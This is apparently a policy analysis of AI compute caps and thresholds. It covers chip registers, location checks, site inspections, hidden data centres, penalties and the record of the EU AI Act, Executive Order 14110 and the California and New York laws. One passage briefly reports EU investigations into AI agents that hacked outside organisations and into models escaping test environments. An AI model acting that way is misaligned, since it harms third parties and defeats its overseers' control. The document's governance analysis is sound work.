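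Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks the same on the hardware as answering customers. So does generating synthetic data. A company could also save its model's answers to paying customers and later train on the best ones, so the same computation would serve both purposes. Under the European Commission's rules, the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts as training, but it is unclear whether answers first produced for customers would count too. Sensors on the chips could not settle this, because it depends on what the company later does with the text.

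## Verification and enforcement

Accurate measurement of every declared data centre would not show whether owners had declared them all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, set out four things that a regulator or treaty partner has to establish:

- The declared computing took place as its owner described.
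- The models, data and code involved comply with the rules.
- Nobody used the declared chips for other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Small violations can also add up, for example if a developer combines unreported work at a known site with hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each check below the real limit, perhaps at half of it.

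Verification has to be more reliable under a treaty than under domestic regulation. A domestic regulator can demand records, enter buildings and prosecute. A treaty partner has none of these powers, and the government it is checking may be helping to hide a violation.

### From the factory to the buyer

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already requires companies that make and package chips to check their customers. If the US government has not approved or authorised a chip's designer, the manufacturer must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*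 (2026), the export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption.

Export licences cover the next stage, the sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review sales of certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal as they did before. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt but must report monthly, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

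An export licence shows the government who is buying chips and how many they want, but not what happens to the chips after a resale. Export licensing also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, so a US cap would need records of domestic sales too.

### A register of chips and their locations

A register would give each chip an ID and record its owner and location until it is destroyed. Inspectors could then calculate how many chips are missing by subtracting the number destroyed and the number at declared sites from the number made.

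Registering new chips is much easier than finding old ones. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, those sold before the register began would make up only 9% of the total after two years. But, as Scher and colleagues argue, the number of these older chips matters more than their share, and that number would hardly fall.

A register is out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without reporting it, so several proposals would have chips confirm where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

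*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away and so cannot be in southern China. A slow response proves much less, because network congestion could also cause it. The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

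Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts periodic audits of the buyer's site as an alternative to a technical mechanism. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill does not force companies to build location tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements to protect US competitiveness.

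Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent the bill needed agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one when she reported. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

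The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", although they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). His account became more believable on November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits. That shows tracking can work with cooperative customers, but tracking customers who try to deceive the software would be a harder test.

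### How many chips go missing

Smuggling into China shows how much hardware governments can lose track of when they control only its sale. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled there, far more than the cases officials have described account for. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. At about $31,000 for an H100, eight deals of $100 million would buy about 26,000 chips, or 4% of Epoch AI's estimate.

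That calculation gives a minimum, and some cases are much larger. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. An indictment from November 2025 describes a route through Thailand and Malaysia, two of the countries that now need licences. Most of the smuggling that Epoch AI infers does not appear in these cases. A register would help to show whether investigators have missed most of it or the estimate is too high.

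### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If they choose chips at random from an owner's list, a small sample has a good chance of revealing a problem:

*chance of finding a problem = 1 − (1 − share of chips affected)^(number checked)*

If 1% of the chips a site lists are missing, checking 300 listed chips at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site lists 30,000 chips or 300,000. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

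The calculation assumes that the owner cannot prepare for the visit. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act provides only for "periodic" audits, which an owner might predict, and wants random or very short-notice visits instead. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the Act's final text may differ. But the objection is sound, because an audit announced weeks ahead mainly tests whether the owner can assemble the right number of chips on one day.

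Inspectors also need a declaration to check. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S. 5054), announced in July 2026, would require every data centre of 25 MW or more to report its electricity, water and backup power, among other things. The government would publish the reports each year, and the bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevented disclosure. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass before the congressional session ends.

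The disclosures the law firm lists do not include chips. A site just under 25 MW would not have to report at all, although it could hold nearly 18,000 H100s and perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over two weeks. Malaysia's plan is closer to what a compute cap would need. Its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

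### Checking what the chips do

Even a complete inventory of chips cannot show whether they were used to train an illegal model. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking, each based on different evidence, and think any one of them could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records that each chip keeps of its own work | Inspectors must trust the chip's makers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
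| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
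| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer would work partly by repeating calculations. A developer would save its model at intervals during training. Inspectors would rerun the training between a few of these saves on a small cluster that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched. A match would show that the declared run took place. The power readings would then indicate whether the site had enough spare capacity for another run.

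The three verification layers that rely on people could start soon, but it is unclear how much they would detect. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, some in more than one version, on a four-point scale. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

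| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software, limits on the networking equipment around chips |
| Needs research and development | Meters that count FLOP on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, tamper-resistant location hardware, off-switches |
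| Speculative | Networking limits built into chips, training runs that start only if several governments approve |

A meter on the chip would help a compute cap most. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they would be easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the stock of chips. Four years to spread may be too pessimistic while the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, because at that rate about nine-tenths of it is less than two years old. Ansari is also concerned that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by some point between 2032 and 2036, when it would be much harder to make every manufacturer fit a meter.

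Limits on networking between chips are less likely to work. One proposal would keep traffic between a chip and any chip outside its authorised group below one gigabyte a second. Ansari found no quantitative study of what limit would stop frontier training without restricting scientific computing. Methods for training across distant sites also keep reducing the bandwidth developers need.

Power use, network traffic and memory use can also indicate what chips are doing. In tests, software using these signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to disguise the training. Even at this accuracy, most flags would be false if training runs were rare. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it will flag nine or ten real runs and about 50 other jobs. That is good enough for choosing which sites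 to inspect, but not for imposing a penalty.

### Could someone hide a data centre?

The answer depends on how large the site has to be, which depends on the cap. The table assumes H100s at 1.4 kW each, 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 4 weeks | 9½ months | 79 years |
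| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

A developer would need a site of more than 100 MW to exceed Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within a year. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power supply of such a site, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Hundreds of builders, suppliers and engineers would also know about it.

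In a month, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10^24 FLOP while using about as much power as 1,200 American homes. Its electricity bill and waste heat would resemble those of many ordinary businesses. If the owner split the chips among several buildings, each would be even less conspicuous. Analysts would then have to rely mostly on sales records and informants, because overhead imagery would show little.

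Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months. Three thousand H100s would reach just under 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so their methods suit a cap at about that level or higher. Enforcing a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require checking much smaller groups of chips.

None of the outside evidence is conclusive, even for large sites. Baker and colleagues use satellite images only to supplement their six verification layers because the images are less robust. Epoch AI's public search misses more than half of the world's AI compute, although most of the owners are presumably not hiding anything. Analysts using power data can mistake other computing for AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often this happens. Intelligence agencies can see more than public researchers, but they keep their capabilities secret, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate the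 odds of detection.

The number of people who know about a secret data centre may affect its chance of being detected as much as its power use does. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then more than 99% with 500 people and 18% with 20. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and frightening the rest.

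Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to cheat. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the agency compares these declarations with evidence from inspections, cameras and samples. A chip register with random inspections would work much the same way.

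The IAEA's history also shows that inspecting declared sites is easier than finding secret ones. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared facilities, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz.

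Chips would be harder to control than uranium in several ways. Nuclear material emits radiation that can be detected at a border, and enrichment can leave particles that inspectors find on a swab long afterwards. Chips emit no such radiation, and a training run leaves no such residue in the building. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of the most weapon-ready material within about a month, but 100,000 hidden H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but a trained model may already have been copied.

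Ansari nevertheless thinks that AI inspectors should adopt the IAEA's security standard of making tampering visible instead of impossible. A government laboratory could probably break into a single chip, but doing so thousands of times would be very expensive and would leave evidence. The more serious danger is that a state secretly alters the chip design or the factory process, because one change would affect every chip.

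### Penalties

A fine deters a company only if it outweighs what the company expects to gain:

*fine × chance of being caught > gain from cheating*

If an illegal model would earn $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter the developer. A higher chance of detection allows a smaller fine.

The fines in Warner's bills are much lower. Under S. 5054, a company that knowingly failed to report would owe up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. That is about 5% of the cost of the 18,000 H100s that a 25 MW site can power, at $40,000 each including servers. A fine of that size might be enough to make companies file a report, but it would not deter them from breaking a cap. The bill also names no federal agency to collect the fines in states that decline to enforce it.

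Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models 21 days before release. Developers that refused would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market, but the agency could not block a release. The bill defines these models by what they can do, not by their training compute.

Cutting off a company's supply of chips may be a stronger threat than a fine, since AI companies need new chips every year. Under the November export rule, data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other restricted countries have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, the chip supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before selling (National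 Law Review). Nuclear agreements handle refusals in a similar way, and a compute cap could too, since inspectors can prove that an owner kept them out more easily than they can prove what was inside.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export control violations 10% to 30% of the fines collected. Officials would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days. The Senate has passed the bill, but it still needs the approval of the House and the president.

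No court can fine a government that breaks a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, then call for a temporary shutdown of the cluster. For a serious violation, other countries could impose sanctions, withdraw from the limits themselves or, at the extreme, attack the site. They would also need to know whether a company had acted without its government's involvement. One test is whether the government reported the violation, since it should usually notice before foreign inspectors do.

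### Secrets, surveillance and remote control

The information inspectors need depends on what the law limits. A cap in megawatts requires meter readings, which reveal little about a company's methods. A cap on training FLOP may require access to the model, its data and its code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Baker and colleagues propose protecting them with computers that both sides have inspected. These machines could take in a large amount of information but release only a little, such as a verdict on compliance. The design is reasonable, but a rival government would have to trust the machines with secrets worth billions of dollars.

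A list of data centres is less sensitive, though it could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

Monitoring computer use also exposes customers, who may include journalists, political groups and companies with legitimate secrets. A government could use a chip register to pressure its critics. Restricting checks to clusters of thousands of chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, would exempt most universities and small companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 16-chip rule would subject many of them to checks, which is a substantial drawback of a low ceiling.

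Remote control creates the greatest security risk. If chips stop working without a valid licence, anyone who steals the licensing key or finds a flaw in the system might be able to disable thousands of them at once, including chips that run software for hospitals or banks. Ansari thinks engineers could probably develop remote disablement but considers it politically speculative, because countries that import chips would resist giving licence issuers so much power.

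Governments can check where chips are without being able to control them. A chip that reports its location but has no remote off-switch gives an attacker less power than one that has both. The reporting software could still contain flaws, and its records would show where the world's most valuable chips are, so it would need independent security testing before any law made it compulsory.

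## What compute thresholds have shown in practice

Since 2023, several laws have used training compute to decide which AI models are subject to extra requirements. These laws are the best available evidence on whether a threshold in FLOP can identify the models that matter, which many proposed caps would also have to do. The record is short, because the first of these rules lasted just under fifteen months, the European Union has been able to enforce its own only since August 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

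| Rule | Trigger | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models), or a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10^25 FLOP (10^24 for biological models) | Ban on certain American investments, with notification from 10^23 | Since January 2025 |
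| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety information, incident reports | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | From January 2027 |

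### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They had to report current and planned training runs, how they protected the model against theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

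The order also covered hardware. Anyone who held a cluster in one data centre, connected by a fast network and with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, had to report its location and computing power. The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations, so a cluster of 70,000 H100s would fall short of the threshold at 16-bit precision but pass it at 8-bit.

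*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) describes the order as the first real example of a compute threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No general-purpose model released while the order was in force seems to have passed 10^26, though at least one biological model, ESM3, passed the lower limit by a factor of ten. The order therefore shows that a government can adopt and revoke a compute threshold quickly, but it provides very little evidence about whether 10^26 was a good number.

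### The EU's line at 10^25

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm). The model's developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must also meet the obligations for all general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

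The European Commission can override the compute threshold in both directions. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on criteria such as the number of users, scalability and access to tools (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models that pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*).

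Little is publicly known about how these procedures have been used. The Commission does not appear to have published the list or said which companies have notified it, and there is no reliable public record that it has designated a model below the threshold or exempted one above it. The best available proxy is the list of companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice, which helps them comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing does not prove that a company has notified the Commission, and companies that refuse to sign must still notify it.

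Models above the threshold that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025)). Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is one of them.

Without an official list, outsiders have to guess which models pose systemic risk. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, classed OpenAI's Luna and Sol models as posing systemic risk because they are large and among the leading models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL also found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The duty to publish a summary applies well below 10^25 FLOP, so the missing summaries suggest that the Act's reach outside Europe and the United States is weak so far.

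In March 2026 an official of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, said larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). In late August the office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office must therefore have a working idea of who those developers are, even though the public does not. A second group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

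A harder test followed in October, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Both companies have almost certainly trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold covered the right developers, but it is unclear what the law requires of them before a model goes on sale.

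The threshold dates from 2023 and appears unchanged. The Commission can change it through secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. As of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set a threshold of 10^26 operations when it was introduced in February 2024. By the time the legislature passed it, the bill covered only models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. Lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million applied to companies that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

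A cost test can make coverage depend on technical choices that have little to do with risk. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, but only $70 million at 8-bit precision. SB 1047 would have covered the 16-bit run and exempted the 8-bit run, even if the two models were equally capable.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test. Every developer of a model above the threshold has transparency duties. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that California's Department of Technology has to review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. The department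 can only recommend a change, so the legislature would have to pass another law to change the threshold.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a cost test like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the cost test with the same $500 million revenue test. New York will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

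Revenue is easier to verify than the cost of a training run because companies already have it audited. Using it as a threshold also spares universities and small firms the heavier duties. But regulators can't tell from revenue what a company is building. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If it spent that money training a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would face only the lighter duties in California.

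### More models every year

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. The earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Epoch found that developers released about two such models a month during 2024. Only a few models seemed to have passed 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 was the clearest case, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a likely one.

More models exceed the thresholds now, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many. At the 2024 pace of about two a month, around 65 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. That may be too low. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which would be a much faster pace. There is no comparable basis for estimating the number above 10^26 FLOP.

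*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% intervals). It expects each year to add more models than the year before. If the total above 10^25 is about 65 at the end of 2026, developers would have to release 1.6 to 10 more a month to land within the forecast. The low end is slower than the pace in 2024, so the count so far fits the forecast and gives no reason to expect fewer models than its lower bound.

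A fixed threshold stops singling out the most advanced models as computing capacity grows. When the EU chose 10^25 FLOP, very few companies had trained a model that large. A site with a million H100-equivalents can perform that much computation in about three and a half hours at 8-bit precision, and 10^26 FLOP in a day and a half. A regulator that meant to watch the few most advanced models will soon be supervising scores of models, many of them years behind the frontier.

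A hundred notifications a year would not overwhelm the AI Office, but a hundred thorough safety evaluations might. One argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is that a model does not become safer because someone else has trained a larger one.

### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of these thresholds, Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable single measure for deciding which general-purpose models need further scrutiny. They favour it because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it, and developers know it early. But they call it an imperfect proxy and say that evaluations of the model, not compute alone, should determine what a developer has to do about a risk.

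Pistillo and colleagues, who include Heim, reach much the same conclusion from a legal perspective. They add that a high threshold spares academics and small companies, because the largest runs cost millions of dollars. They want any threshold to include a way to update it. They also suggest that courts could use compute as evidence in negligence cases, since the developer of an unusually large model had more reason to foresee harm.

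In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well compute predicts what a model can do, using eleven model families. He predicted the scores of larger models from those of models with a tenth of the compute. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average over a broad set of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for single tasks.

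Regulators mostly worry about specific abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Owen's result suggests that compute is a decent guide to a model's general capability but a poor one to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. This is compatible with using compute to choose which models to test, but it is a serious problem for any rule that uses compute alone to judge whether a model is dangerous.

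### The case against

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

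One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023. Llama 3 8B, released the next year, outperformed it with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Meta trained its small model on far more text, so the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in size. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much.

Hooker and the defenders of thresholds disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. She also proposes better thresholds, such as one set at a percentile of recent models and combined with other signs of risk. They differ on how often a compute threshold misses a model that matters. There was little evidence on this in mid-2024, because the most capable models were still nearly always among the largest.

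DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, strengthened Hooker's case. Training it took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. It scored about 80% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 23% with nearly ten times the training compute. R1's training helps most in subjects like mathematics, so the comparison favours it, but R1 also did well in programming and science. A regulator relying on training compute alone would have examined Meta's model closely and overlooked DeepSeek's.

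A frontier model can be more capable than one that took more compute to train, even when the same company made both. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the better model. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, where each extra chip brought larger gains at the time. Epoch AI expected the next generation to return to larger training runs, so the example is not evidence that scale has stopped mattering.

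Capability can also rise without any increase in training compute. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of a set of AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each and a scoring program chose among them.

Distillation from a larger model further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 worked examples and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller model scored 73% on the AIME, a mathematics exam, which was close to R1's score. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Alibaba's original model.

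Ansari describes four ways around a training compute threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute on inference. The EU's counting rules cover some of the first three, because they include earlier training in certain cases, but they do not cover inference compute.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise a different concern, that developers might stop training just below a threshold and leave their models more prone to errors. This is unlikely for the leading companies, since their largest runs are far past 10^25 and the duties cost little compared with the training. It is more plausible for a smaller company whose next model would be near the threshold.

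Developers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk must monitor them and report serious incidents after release. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that developers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty, so a model that the threshold misses escapes this oversight too. The paper asks the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds, and its backers include Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but filling this gap would mean stricter regulation. The Commission could also fill it for a single model by designating that model as posing systemic risk, if it noticed the model in time.

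### Ways to repair a threshold

A threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a certain level of capability has to fall, because better methods reach that level with less compute. Calls to "update" the EU's figure can mean either. Raising it would relieve companies of duties, and lowering it would extend those duties to many more companies, including developers of models that run on a single server. A legislature should therefore say what a threshold is for before it delegates the power to move it.

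Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. However, a company could not be sure of its duties without knowing how much compute its rivals had used. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A single run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would immediately raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models between the old and new thresholds would no longer be covered, even though they had been considered worrying enough to supervise.

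A regulator could add duties for companies that run models, not only those that train them. Ansari assesses twenty such measures, including checks that a provider is running the model it claims to run, controls on what AI agents may do, and monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.

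The rating shows only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari finds no measure adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it, and further training can remove safeguards built into a model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

Cloud companies could do much of the checking, because they already know who their customers are. But AI services receive an enormous number of requests, many of them from other software, and checking these intrudes on users' privacy far more than asking a developer about one training run. Checks would also miss models that people download and run on their own computers. They would be most useful for the largest commercial services, where much of the world's inference takes place.

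Tests of what a model can do address the actual concern more directly than a FLOP count does, and the EU's designation criteria leave room for them. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of models after release, so a low score may not hold a few months later. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn dislike FLOP thresholds but warn that a qualitative test with many parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. A regulator can avoid most of these problems by using compute to decide who gets tested and the test results to decide what happens next, provided it can also require tests of small models that look dangerous.

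**Regulating the company.** In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose placing duties on developers selected by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Such a rule would cover everything the company does, including experiments, internal use of unreleased models, and small models distilled from large ones. It would also cover the incidents the EU is now investigating, which happened during testing. But it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

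Parts of existing law already work this way. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. But these duties apply only to developers of models with systemic risk, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold identifies most of those models. SB 53's revenue test also applies only after a company has passed 10^26 FLOP. A truly company-based rule would have to drop the FLOP test or make it one of several ways for a company to be covered.

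### If the threshold were a ceiling

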